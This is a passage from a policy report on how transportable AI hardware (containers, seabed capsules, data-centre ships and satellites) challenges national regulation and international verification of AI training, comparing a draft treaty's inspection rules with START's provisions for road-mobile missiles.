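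By then the dispute over what counts as temporary had spread to Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, where xAI was installing turbines to power Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator allowed the company to run turbines on trailers without an air permit, on the grounds that they were mobile. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over them in April 2026.

The same problem could arise with containers of chips. England, for instance, lets landowners use open land for most purposes for up to 28 days a year without planning permission, and they can put up movable structures for that use. A data centre that stayed for three weeks might fit within that limit, though its generators and noise could still need approval. An owner with several plots could move a container between them and keep it working for much of the year without applying for planning permission. The public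 would then lose planning applications as one of its best sources of information about new sites.

The federal rule on replacement engines offers a way to prevent this. It counts the time that any engine has done the job at a location, so an operator can't restart the count by swapping one trailer for another. A rule for data centres could likewise count the total time that a pad has held AI hardware, regardless of which containers held it. That rule would miss a container that kept moving between sites, so the authority would also need to record how long each set of chips had been working.

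### Rules that follow the developer

Under the European Union's AI Act, the main duties for large models fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU. These duties apply wherever the company and its data centre are located. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

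When hardware moves, a rule based on the total computing used to train a model works much better than a limit on each building. A developer could train a model in 63 containers on four continents and change half of the sites along the way, and all of the computing would still count towards the model's total.

The weakness is that the Commission depends largely on the provider's own records to learn the total, as Ansari pointed out. A developer that hides its containers can also leave the computing done in them out of that total. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that sells to millions of Europeans therefore has good reason to cooperate, but one that trains a model in secret and never offers it in Europe has almost none.

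Models are also harder to follow after their release. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it in a containerised data centre without becoming its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who trains the model further normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, one pod of B300s would need about 74 days to reach that threshold, but the pod's owner could remove the model's safeguards in far less time.

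The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army that runs its own models in its own containers therefore has no duties under the Act, and it has no outside customers who would bring it under the November rule. The United States still has some control when it decides whether to sell the chips, and if the sale needs a licence, it can attach conditions. After delivery, it would have to persuade the army to let someone check that the conditions are being met.

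## Data centres at sea, on the seabed and in orbit

A container of AI chips on land is always in some country, whose officials can usually reach it. A ship on the high seas or a satellite in orbit is outside every country's territory. A capsule on the seabed is normally in one country's waters, but inspectors can't open it without a crane barge. Data centres of all three kinds exist, though they seem to hold very little AI hardware so far.

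### On the seabed

A seabed data centre is a sealed steel capsule full of servers, with a cable to the shore for electricity and data. Microsoft tested the idea in Project Natick. In its main trial, a capsule with 864 servers lay 36 metres deep off the Orkney Islands in Scotland from June 2018 to July 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts and contained no GPUs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a September 2026 study by James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser, describes the trial. Less than 1 per cent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft had filled the capsule with dry nitrogen, which prevents corrosion, and no technicians were inside to knock cables loose. But nobody could repair the servers that failed, and Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

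The Chinese company Highlander is the only one that runs seabed data centres commercially. It has two capsules about 35 metres deep off Hainan, each with roughly 400 servers, and wants to have 100 capsules. Its Shanghai site, which is only partly under water, opened in May 2026. It has 192 racks and was drawing 2.3 megawatts, almost all of it from an offshore wind farm, and Highlander plans to expand it to 24 megawatts. The company hasn't disclosed which chips it uses at either site. The American start-up NetworkOcean claims to have reserved 2,048 H100s for its own project, but two Californian agencies objected that it lacked permits for a test capsule in San Francisco Bay.

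Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100s in such capsules. The chips and their supporting equipment would need 150 to 200 megawatts. At 2 megawatts each, which is more than any verified capsule has drawn, the state would need 75 to 100 capsules on 2 to 9 hectares of seabed. Submarine cables already carry far more power than the chips and equipment would need, and the sea would provide the cooling.

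Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Some of these faults require a technician to unplug and reconnect an optical connector or clean dust off a fibre. Natick's low failure rate is a poor guide here because its ordinary servers didn't depend on thousands of optical links, and nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in those links.

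The state would therefore have to repair faults under water, install many spare chips and connections, or raise faulty capsules. The American company Subsea Cloud says raising a capsule takes 4 to 16 hours with its lighter design, but nobody has verified that figure. Each capsule raised would also remove 1,000 or more chips from the run.

### Traces in the water

A cluster of that size would warm the sea, but probably not enough for a satellite to notice. The rise in temperature depends on how much water flows past to carry the heat away:

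temperature rise = *P* / (*c* × *v* × *w* × *h*)

*P* is the heat released per second, *v* is the speed of the current, *w* is the width of the cluster and *h* is the depth of water that the heat mixes into. *c* is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by 1°C, about 4 million joules. If a cluster 100 metres wide releases 200 megawatts and the heat mixes into a 10-metre depth of water, a current of 0.17 metres per second is enough to keep the temperature rise to 0.3°C. Coastal currents are usually faster than that, and the sea's surface temperature naturally varies by at least 0.3°C.

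In a lake or sheltered bay with almost no current, 150 megawatts of heat could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C. An owner who wanted to hide the heat would have to avoid calm water, where construction would be easiest. Even in calm water, the available satellites aren't ideal for detecting this warming. Landsat-8's thermal images have pixels 100 metres wide, and the sharper HotSat-2 lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air.

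Sound is slightly more promising. The transformers in the capsules would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone within about 5 to 20 kilometres could detect it. But a capsule near the coast would be well inside the owner's territorial sea, which can extend 22 kilometres from shore, so the microphone would probably have to be inside it too. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum. To confirm that the source was a data centre, the searchers would probably have to send an underwater drone with sonar, which the owner might hear.

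The owner is much more likely to attract attention while building or servicing the site. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the shipyards that can make large pressure-proof hulls are well known and visible from space. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay heavy power cables. Analysts can track these ships and look for unexplained work near a coast. Repair vessels that kept returning to the same spot would also be suspicious. These methods would miss a cable that a state laid before an agreement began, or one that looked like part of a wind farm.

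Teague and colleagues conclude that training AI models on the seabed is possible, but that a state would more likely use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can walk up to the racks. That seems right, although the study's figures for area, heat and sound are order-of-magnitude estimates. The loudness estimate could be off by 15 decibels in either direction, a factor of about 30 in sound intensity.

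Repairs are a much smaller problem for a single capsule, especially one that runs inference, where a broken server wouldn't stop the others. A capsule with 576 B300s could also reach 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks, as a pod on land could, perhaps before many of its chips failed. It would need only one modest power cable and one visit from a crane barge, so surveillance of shipyards and large cable ships would be less likely to reveal it.

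The coastal state is responsible for nearly any practical site at sea or on the seabed. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state has sovereignty over its territorial sea and the seabed beneath it, so foreign inspectors need its permission, as on land. The exclusive economic zone lies beyond the territorial sea and extends up to 370 kilometres from the coast. Nobody may build an installation there for economic purposes without the coastal state's consent.

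### Ships and barges

A barge in Stockton, California, is widely regarded as the first working floating data centre, according to MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers*. Its builders reused a 1970s hull, and it has operated for several years. MarineLink doesn't report how much power the barge draws or whether it holds AI accelerators.

Most other projects are still designs or agreements:

- The Singaporean shipbuilder Seatrium has a design for a 30-megawatt barge moored at a jetty, with its own power supply. The certification company Bureau Veritas has approved it in principle, as the trade magazine Offshore reports.
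- Mocean Energy, a British company, proposes units of 0.5 to 1 megawatt that run on wave and solar power and communicate by satellite. It intends them mainly for inference.
- The Japanese companies Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Hitachi plan to convert retired ships and start operating them no earlier than 2027, according to Maruccia, in *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers*.
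- A consortium led by the shipping company NYK presented a floating data centre for harbours in October, which MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) describes as a step towards sites further out.

Other companies have proposed offshore data centres of up to 200 megawatts, according to Chernicoff (2026), in *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale*.

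Seatrium's barge would be a large AI site. If all of its 30 megawatts went to computing, it could power 25 pods of 576 B300s, which together could perform 10^25 FLOP in about nine days. It would be moored beside a jetty, and the Japanese projects would also stay in port, where power, fibre and technicians are nearby. While they remain there, inspectors could treat them much like buildings on the quay. But a tug could tow one away with all its equipment still connected, which avoids most of the work of moving a container.

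### From the harbour to the high seas

Every ship has a flag state, the country where its owner has registered it. The flag state's law applies on board wherever the ship goes, but other countries' powers over the ship depend on where it is. Suppose a company registers a ship in Panama, fills it with AI chips and sails it to the Netherlands.

When a ship carrying a data centre is in a Dutch harbour, the Netherlands is the port state. Its officials can board the ship, count the chips, set conditions for entry and detain the ship if it breaks Dutch law.

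In the Dutch territorial sea, the Netherlands is the coastal state, and the ship has a right of innocent passage. It can sail through without permission if it keeps moving and doesn't threaten the country's peace, order or security. If the ship anchored there to run its computers, it would lose that right. The Netherlands might even object to computing while the ship is moving, because the convention also excludes activities that have no direct bearing on the passage, though that argument is untested.

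In the Dutch exclusive economic zone, a passing ship registered in Panama is mainly under Panamanian jurisdiction. But the Netherlands controls economic installations in the zone, so a barge anchored there for months might need Dutch permission. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea doesn't define the difference between a ship and an installation, and the two governments could easily disagree about which the barge is.

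On the high seas, a data-centre ship registered in Panama is under Panama's jurisdiction alone. Another country's warship may board it without Panama's consent only on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy or slave trading, or if the ship has no nationality. Secret AI training isn't one of them. Panama could agree to a boarding, and it already has an agreement with the United States about ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. But an owner worried about a boarding can register the ship in a less cooperative country.

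Warships are immune from foreign inspection, even in port. A port state can only refuse them entry or tell them to leave. No foreign inspector could have opened the Armada container on the USS Cooperstown without American consent. A navy could in theory run far more computing on an aircraft carrier. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. But a carrier would be a poor place to hide computers, because the ship needs that power itself and rivals watch carriers closely.

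### Following a ship

Ships are often easier to follow than lorries. Under international rules, a ship of 300 gross tonnage or more that sails between countries must carry a transponder that broadcasts its identity, position and speed, and satellites can receive the signal in mid-ocean. Lorries have no comparable worldwide system.

A ship's crew can switch off its transponder or make it send a false position. Analysts catch some of these ships by comparing transponder signals with images from radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. Teague and colleagues note that this method already helps enforce sanctions and fishing rules. It works less well for warships, which don't have to broadcast, and for barges without engines, which may have no transponder of their own.

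One pod would be hard to notice among thousands of containers on a cargo ship, and a transponder shows where the ship is but not what it carries. Large container ships already generate several megawatts, partly for refrigerated cargo. At 1.2 megawatts, the pod would need about 8,000 litres of diesel a day, so it could run for weeks on fuel the ship might carry anyway. The owner would have to supply cooling water, but an air-gapped pod wouldn't need a data link.

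Such a pod could also compute while it travelled. A pod on a lorry is idle during every move, but a ship's generators and pumps can run throughout the voyage, so the pod could finish a three-week training run without the ship calling at a port. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this with a full pod, and vibration and salt air might cause many faults. But the Cooperstown exercise suggests that a smaller unit can work aboard a ship.

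### In orbit

The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and ran a Google language model on it. Google launched its own prototype, Project Suncatcher, on 1 October 2026 with four TPUs, its in-house AI accelerators. The chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because they would otherwise overheat, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). The satellite's solar panels produce about one kilowatt. Together, the two satellites carry five AI chips, fewer than a single eight-GPU server.

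Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. Its long-term design has 81 satellites flying within a one-kilometre radius. If each carried 50 chips, the cluster would hold about 4,000, roughly the number in seven pods. Google thinks this could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram, from the current range of $1,500 to $2,900, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. At current prices, launching a 4-tonne satellite costs $6 million to $12 million.

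On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates American radio frequencies, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million computing satellites for its Starmind network. Elon Musk has promised a first launch in late 2027, and Nvidia will supply the chips, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. Legally, SpaceX has until November 2033 to deploy one satellite, until 2035 to deploy 100,000 and until 2040 to deploy the full million, as Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

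The million satellites is a maximum, and SpaceX may launch far fewer. If the company waited until 2033 to start, it would have to launch an average of 137 satellites a day to meet the 2035 deadline, according to Libnanews' *SpaceX* (2026). That is about twelve times the rate at which all operators worldwide put payloads into orbit in 2025.

Cooling is one of the hardest problems. Space is cold, but it contains no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. GAO's *Data Centers in Space* (2026), a briefing by the US Congress's audit office, also calls this a potentially major engineering challenge. The heat that a surface radiates is:

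*P* = *ε* × *σ* × *A* × *T*⁴

*A* is the area in square metres and *T* the temperature in kelvin. *σ* is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10^-8, and *ε* measures how well the surface radiates, with a maximum of 1. At 57°C (330 kelvin) and *ε* = 0.9, each square metre radiates about 600 watts. A 1.2-megawatt pod would therefore need 2,000 square metres of radiating surface, which a 1,000-square-metre panel could provide by radiating from both sides. It would need more if sunlight warmed the panel. The solar panels for the same pod would cover about 3,000 square metres.

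Repairs are even harder in orbit than on the seabed. Brandon Lucia, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that repairs there could cost 10 or even 100 times as much as on the ground, according to Mediasat's *Google sends prototype satellite for space data centers into orbit* (2026). Operators will probably leave broken chips where they are and launch replacements.

### Which state controls a satellite

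Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. States must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do there. An American court or regulator can therefore give SpaceX orders about a Starmind satellite even while it passes over China, and China has no right to board it.

A satellite's registration is also harder to change than a ship's flag. Only a launching state, meaning one that launched the satellite, paid for the launch or provided the territory or launch site, can register it. If SpaceX sold a satellite to a Norwegian company after launch, Norway wouldn't become a launching state, so the satellite would normally stay on the American register. The launching states also remain liable for damage the satellite causes.

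The law is less clear about the data, because existing data laws assume that servers stay in one place. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) describes how a job can start in one country, pass through satellites registered in others and deliver its results somewhere else. The study proposes software that checks the legal restrictions before assigning a job to a satellite and keeps a tamper-evident record of where the job ran.

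### Counting chips before launch

Governments, companies and amateur observers track satellites, and anyone can look up most of their orbits. An operator can't secretly move a satellite to another country, and a smuggler can't take the chips out, but it is difficult to find out what is inside.

The Outer Space Treaty has no inspection system for satellites in orbit. It provides for visits to other states' stations and vehicles only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) argues that a limited number of platforms could check even very large constellations for compliance with that ban. However, a test for nuclear material wouldn't identify or count AI chips.

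Inspectors therefore have to do most of their work on the ground. They could record serial numbers in the factory, seal each satellite and check the seals at the launch site. The small number of launch sites would help, although inspecting 137 satellites a day would need a large team. In the United States, the authority for such checks is unclear. The FCC said that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, and Brookings' *Orbital data centers feasibility gap is a governance risk* describes how responsibility for space communications is divided among several agencies.

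After launch, observers can still estimate the maximum computing power of a satellite from the area of its solar panels. A square metre of panel in orbit produces at most about 400 watts. If images from another satellite show 100 square metres of panels, the computers on board can't draw more than about 40 kilowatts for long, which is enough for roughly 19 B300s. This estimate could reveal that an operator had declared far too few chips, but it would not detect a few undeclared ones.

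### Finding, inspecting and shutting down

| Site | Ease of finding | Ease of inspecting | Ease of shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | Fair during construction and servicing, poor afterwards | Poor, because a crew has to raise the capsule | Good for the coastal state, poor for others |
| Ship or barge | Good for most ships, poor for chips hidden among cargo | Good in port, poor at sea without the flag state's consent | Good in port, poor at sea without the flag state's help |
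| Orbit | Good | Good before launch, almost impossible afterwards | Good for the operator and its government, poor for others |

The coastal state can shut down a seabed data centre by disconnecting its cable on shore. A hostile state could cut the cable at sea and might never be identified, as the explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 showed. Underwater loudspeakers tuned to about 5 kilohertz can make hard drives fail within minutes, but they would do much less damage to servers that use solid-state storage.

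A port state can detain a ship and cut off its shore power, but the ship's own generators could keep the chips running until officials boarded it. Once the ship is at sea, other countries can refuse it fuel and entry to their ports. A ship with a single pod might be able to operate for weeks without either, but a 30-megawatt vessel would burn about 200,000 litres of diesel a day, so it would need regular fuel deliveries unless it had another source of power.

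Whoever can send a satellite valid commands can control it. Starmind will communicate by laser through SpaceX's Starlink network, with radio as a backup for control, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026). The United States could order SpaceX to switch the computers off over either link. Another country could ban ground stations on its territory or complain about radio interference, but the satellite would keep flying and could send its results elsewhere. Destroying it with a missile would scatter debris that endangers other satellites, including those of the country that fired the missile.

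## How an international agreement could cover hardware that moves

No publicly known agreement between states limits how much AI hardware a country may own or lets foreign inspectors count it. Export rules are national laws, even where allied governments coordinate them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limits on computing.

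Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would cover AI hardware that moves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would create a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict AI training and the chips it needs. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. But because they wrote their proposal as treaty articles, we can work out what would happen to a particular container.

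### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware capable of breaking an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks:

1. Keep new chips inside the regime, by tracking them from the factory to a monitored site.
2. Find existing chips that are outside the regime.
3. Prevent misuse of the chips inside it.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training methods improve and an agreement has to cover smaller groups of chips. Tracking new chips remains feasible because few factories make them, and governments could halt production if tracking broke down. Preventing misuse also remains feasible because inspectors monitor each chip and can have a whole facility switched off if in doubt. The search for hidden chips has no such last resort, and small sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

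Mobility makes hidden chips somewhat harder to find, but it has a bigger effect on oversight of the chips inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if an authority tracks every new chip, it has to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. That assumes known chips stay where they are. If a container can leave a monitored site and disappear, its chips become hidden, and the authority has to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts. Switching off a facility is also less reliable as a last resort when the hardware can leave with its own generator.

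### Gathering chips in declared facilities

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include challenge inspections. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would gather the chips into monitored facilities.

The rule applies to any group of chips with more output or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second. A single server with eight B300s exceeds both limits. Every such group must be in a facility that its government has declared to the agreement's technical body, and inspectors must be able to monitor it.

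Owners would keep ownership of their chips. Data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are. Owners of groups of chips below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into larger facilities and use them over a network. A B300 pod, at about 1,300 H100-equivalents, falls between these sizes, and the draft leaves its treatment open.

Several provisions concern transport:

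- Each government submits a register of its chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days.
- It announces any planned transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch the move.
- If the chips are going abroad, both governments agree the route, custody and receipt with the technical body.
- An emergency transfer for safety or security reasons can go ahead at once. The government reports it as soon as it can, and the technical body checks it afterwards.
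- Owners may not rotate small groups of chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

The draft doesn't define a transfer, but the provisions on routes and observers suggest that it includes moving chips without selling them.

A military container with four B300 servers, or about 73 H100-equivalents, could stand at a declared base, where the draft agreement would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. To use it elsewhere, the army would have to announce the move two weeks ahead. It could call every deployment an emergency, but the notice rule would then have very little effect. The destination would have to be a declared facility too. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to travel from an international airport to any facility within 12 hours, which would exclude a ship at sea. They would also ban deliberate concealment from satellites, so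 even a camouflage net might break the agreement.

A hospital with one server of eight H100s would be well below the limit, but replacing it with a server of about the same size containing eight B300s would put the hospital above it. The draft allows exemptions for medical technology from its training rules but not from its hardware rules, so the hospital would probably have to put the new server in a monitored data centre and use it remotely. That would be fine for research, but not for a system that doctors need during a network failure.

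A disaster-relief trailer with two B300 servers would also be above the limit. Its operator couldn't give two weeks' notice before responding to an earthquake, so the trailer would have to travel under the emergency provision. But that provision covers only the transfer. The trailer would then be operating somewhere that isn't a declared facility, such as a school car park, and the draft sets no date for its return. Governments could solve this by declaring relief units in advance, fitting them with monitoring equipment and agreeing how long they may stay away.

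The draft is also inconsistent about when such units would come under control. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to gather every group above the limit, but the implementation plan allows two years for groups between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Both the military container and the relief trailer are in that range.

Scher and colleagues want to gather chips because they don't trust remote monitoring of current chips. They cite an estimate that robust security features would take another two to five years to develop. Owners would then have to replace their chips or add the features to existing ones. If this worked, governments would have less reason to insist on fixed facilities.

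### Which checks survive a move

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, which they call layers. Any one layer, fully implemented, should be enough to verify compliance, so a state would have to defeat several to cheat. The first two columns below are based on their descriptions, while the effects of movement are this report's inferences.

| Layer | What it provides | Effect of moving the unit |
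|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of what each chip computed | Travels with the chips |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange | Travels if sealed inside the container |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check on the total amount of computing | Internal sensors travel, but meters on the site's supply stay behind |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Fewer staff at each site, but drivers and crane crews also know about it |
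| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Inspectors may struggle to find a crew that has moved on |
| National intelligence | Images, intercepted messages and informants | Images may miss the unit, but informants can still report it |

The chips' own security features would survive a move best, but they still have severe security problems. Taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, though each would need protection from tampering. Vibration on the road could also break a seal or damage a sensor, so inspectors would need to check the equipment after every journey.

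Inspectors might also have to check a sensor's readings by repeating part of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trust. The owner of an air-gapped container could send the necessary data on a drive, but if the owner were an army, it would have to trust the inspectors with that data. Until the technical layers are ready, oversight of mobile units would depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

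### Missiles on lorries

The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union covered nuclear missiles that armies drove around on lorries to make them hard to destroy. The treaty had to let both sides count the missiles without constantly revealing where each one was. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also uses START as a model and compares checking that a state has closed a data centre with checking that it has given up nuclear weapons.

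The US State Department's *START Treaty* limited each side to 6,000 warheads on its deployed missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,100 could be on mobile land-based missiles. The rules for road-mobile missiles worked as follows:

- Each launcher had a home base of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers. Around the bases was a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, where launchers could go on exercises.
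- Each side had to notify the other when it relocated launchers to a different base.
- Every missile for a mobile launcher had a unique identifying mark that inspectors could read.
- American inspectors watched the gates of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock.
- Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to display the launchers at chosen bases. Within 12 hours, the host had to open the shelter roofs and leave the launchers in view of satellites.

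*Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* also limited supporting equipment. It allowed at most 30 transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry road-mobile missiles and load them onto launchers. An AI agreement could similarly limit or register the prepared pads where a container can get power and cooling, since a container is of little use without one.

START also let either side disperse its launchers and suspend some notices and inspections in a crisis. Its ban on concealment didn't apply to normal camouflage at missile bases and in deployment areas. Armies accepted inspections partly because the treaty left them these freedoms.

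The system needed a lot of detailed agreement. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* lists nine documents besides the treaty itself, including a protocol on inspections and continuous monitoring. But the system worked in practice. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

AI chips would be much harder to manage than road-mobile missiles. The Soviet Union declared 288 road-mobile launchers in 1990, whereas the leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted would fill about 35,000 containers holding 576 chips each. The missiles were also more than 20 metres long and belonged to an army, while most chips belong to companies and are small enough to be carried out of a container in a suitcase.

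Hidden chips can be used without anyone outside noticing, whereas a missile hidden in a forest could deter an enemy but could not be fired without revealing itself. The chips' owner can also keep the trained model even if inspectors later find the chips. An AI agreement therefore has to provide for checks on what the chips are used for as well as how many there are.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

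Bitcoin miners compete to add entries to the currency's public ledger, using specialised computers. They need cheap electricity but very little bandwidth, and many keep their machines in shipping containers. When China banned mining in 2021, miners there had to move abroad, hide or shut down.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from about 75 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, just before the ban. Its estimates for China were zero for July and August 2021, 22 per cent for September and 21 per cent for January 2022. The American share rose from 17 per cent in April 2021 to 35 per cent in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8 to 18 per cent. Some of those gains came from new machines and some from the fall in the world total when Chinese mines closed.

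These figures are weak evidence of how much mining stopped. The centre relied on data from a few mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share the rewards. These pools represented less than half of the world's mining. They located miners by their internet addresses, which a miner can disguise by connecting through another country. The centre thought many Chinese miners had probably kept working in secret during the summer and later became less careful about hiding their location. The figures therefore probably exaggerate both the fall to zero and the sudden recovery.

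Even so, the ban shows that movable computing can leave a country within months and that even a powerful government may fail to eliminate what remains. An AI agreement that only some countries join could push containers into the others. To prevent this, the draft would have members refuse almost all chip sales and transfers to non-members.

Hidden AI hardware would leave less evidence than hidden bitcoin mines did. Miners have to connect to the bitcoin network to earn anything, which let researchers estimate their locations, whereas a containerised AI pod can run air-gapped. But a pod costs about $25 million and comes from a small number of suppliers, so it is easier to trace before it disappears than a few cheap mining machines.

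### A regime for transportable units

A workable regime could combine provisions from the draft and START with some additions for transportable units. It would have seven steps.

The first is registration. The draft already requires serial numbers, locations and details of the connections between chips. But updates every 90 days are too infrequent for a unit that works for three weeks and then spends two weeks moving, because it could change sites twice between them. The owner would need to update the register at every move and list the container, its generators and the pads it might use.

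The unit then needs an identifying mark and seals. START used marks to identify missiles, and Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material at nuclear sites. Inspectors could seal each server and record which chips are inside, so that nobody could move the chips out unnoticed and leave the registered container behind.

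The owner would give notice before moving a unit. Fourteen days is reasonable for a commercial unit, because preparing the next site usually takes longer than that. For an army, the agreement could use deployment areas like those in START, allowing small units to move freely within a region and requiring advance notice only when a unit was going to leave it.

Inspectors would check the unit when it arrives, before it starts running. They would compare the chips with the register, replace broken seals and test the monitoring equipment. The draft lets them observe transfers but doesn't require an inspection on arrival. A 1.2-megawatt pod that had to wait three days for inspectors would lose about $60,000 in hardware value, at the rate Bontigui and colleagues estimated.

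After the unit starts work, an unexplained silence triggers an alarm. How long an authority can wait depends on how much the unit could compute in the meantime. According to Scher and colleagues, 100 H100-equivalents would need about 117 days to reach their training limit of 10^24 FLOP, using eight-bit numbers at half their peak speed. A unit with *N* H100-equivalents would therefore reach a share *s* of that limit in:

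*T* = *s* × 11,700 / *N* days

If the authority wanted to act before a silent unit could reach half the limit, it could let the 73-unit military container stay silent for about 80 days, but a B300 pod for only four and a half. An army could then keep a small container silent for weeks. The authority would have to count all of one owner's silent units together, because ten such military containers could jointly reach half the limit in eight days.

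If the owner can't explain the silence, or if there is evidence of an undeclared unit, another state can request a challenge inspection. Under the draft, the host must give access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Officials may watch the site during that time and inspect any vehicle that leaves. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

A serious weakness of this procedure is that the coalition's executive council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so even a strong right to inspect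 may go unused.

A party requesting an inspection of transportable hardware should name the unit as well as the site. The host would then have to produce the unit wherever it was, much as START required parties to display launchers. An undeclared unit has no registered number, so the requesting party would have to describe an area and ask the host to stop heavy loads from leaving it.

The last step is a graded response. If an owner gives notice late, the authority could inspect more often. If a unit stops communicating without a good reason, the authority could switch it off until inspectors have examined it. For a deliberate violation, the draft allows the council to demand that the owner give up the hardware, or to call for sanctions.

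The costs of these steps in the table are inferred.

| Step | Basis | Cost in secrecy | Cost in military readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Draft, with faster updates inferred | Reveals how many units and chips an army has | Small |
| Sealed identity | START and nuclear inspections, with seals on servers inferred | Reveals when crews open the servers | Repairs take longer |
| Notice before a move | Draft and START, with the exemption for small units inferred | Reveals plans in advance | High for long moves, small within an agreed region |
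| Inspection on arrival | Mostly inferred | Shows foreigners the site and what is nearby | The unit waits for inspectors |
| Alarm on silence | Inferred | Radio reports can reveal the position | Limits how long a unit can stay off the air |
| Challenge inspection | Draft, with requests that follow the unit inferred | Lets foreigners into a base at short notice | The unit has to stay put |
| Graded response | Draft, with the lower levels inferred | Investigators may demand records | The army may lose the unit |

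### Responding to a violation

Detecting a violation is of little use unless someone can respond to it, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response out of their analysis. The draft's ordinary dispute procedure could be too slow for a data centre in a movable container. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the complaint came a week after the unit's last signal, and the council then ordered an inspection with a day's notice, inspectors might arrive 13 days after that signal. In that time, a well-prepared owner could almost have the unit working somewhere else.

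Inspectors could go straight to a challenge inspection if they had credible evidence, but a lorry could still move the hardware 800 kilometres in the 24 hours before they got in. Having officials or satellites watch the site from the moment of the request would help. The agreement could also treat failure to produce a registered unit as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a breach, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The owner would then gain less by moving the unit, because its absence would count as evidence of a breach.

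Seizing the hardware works best when a private owner has broken the rules and the host government wants to enforce them. Police can stop a 20-tonne container more easily than they can find a bag of AI chips. If the government itself has broken the rules, other states can seize the container only if it enters territory they control or if they use force.

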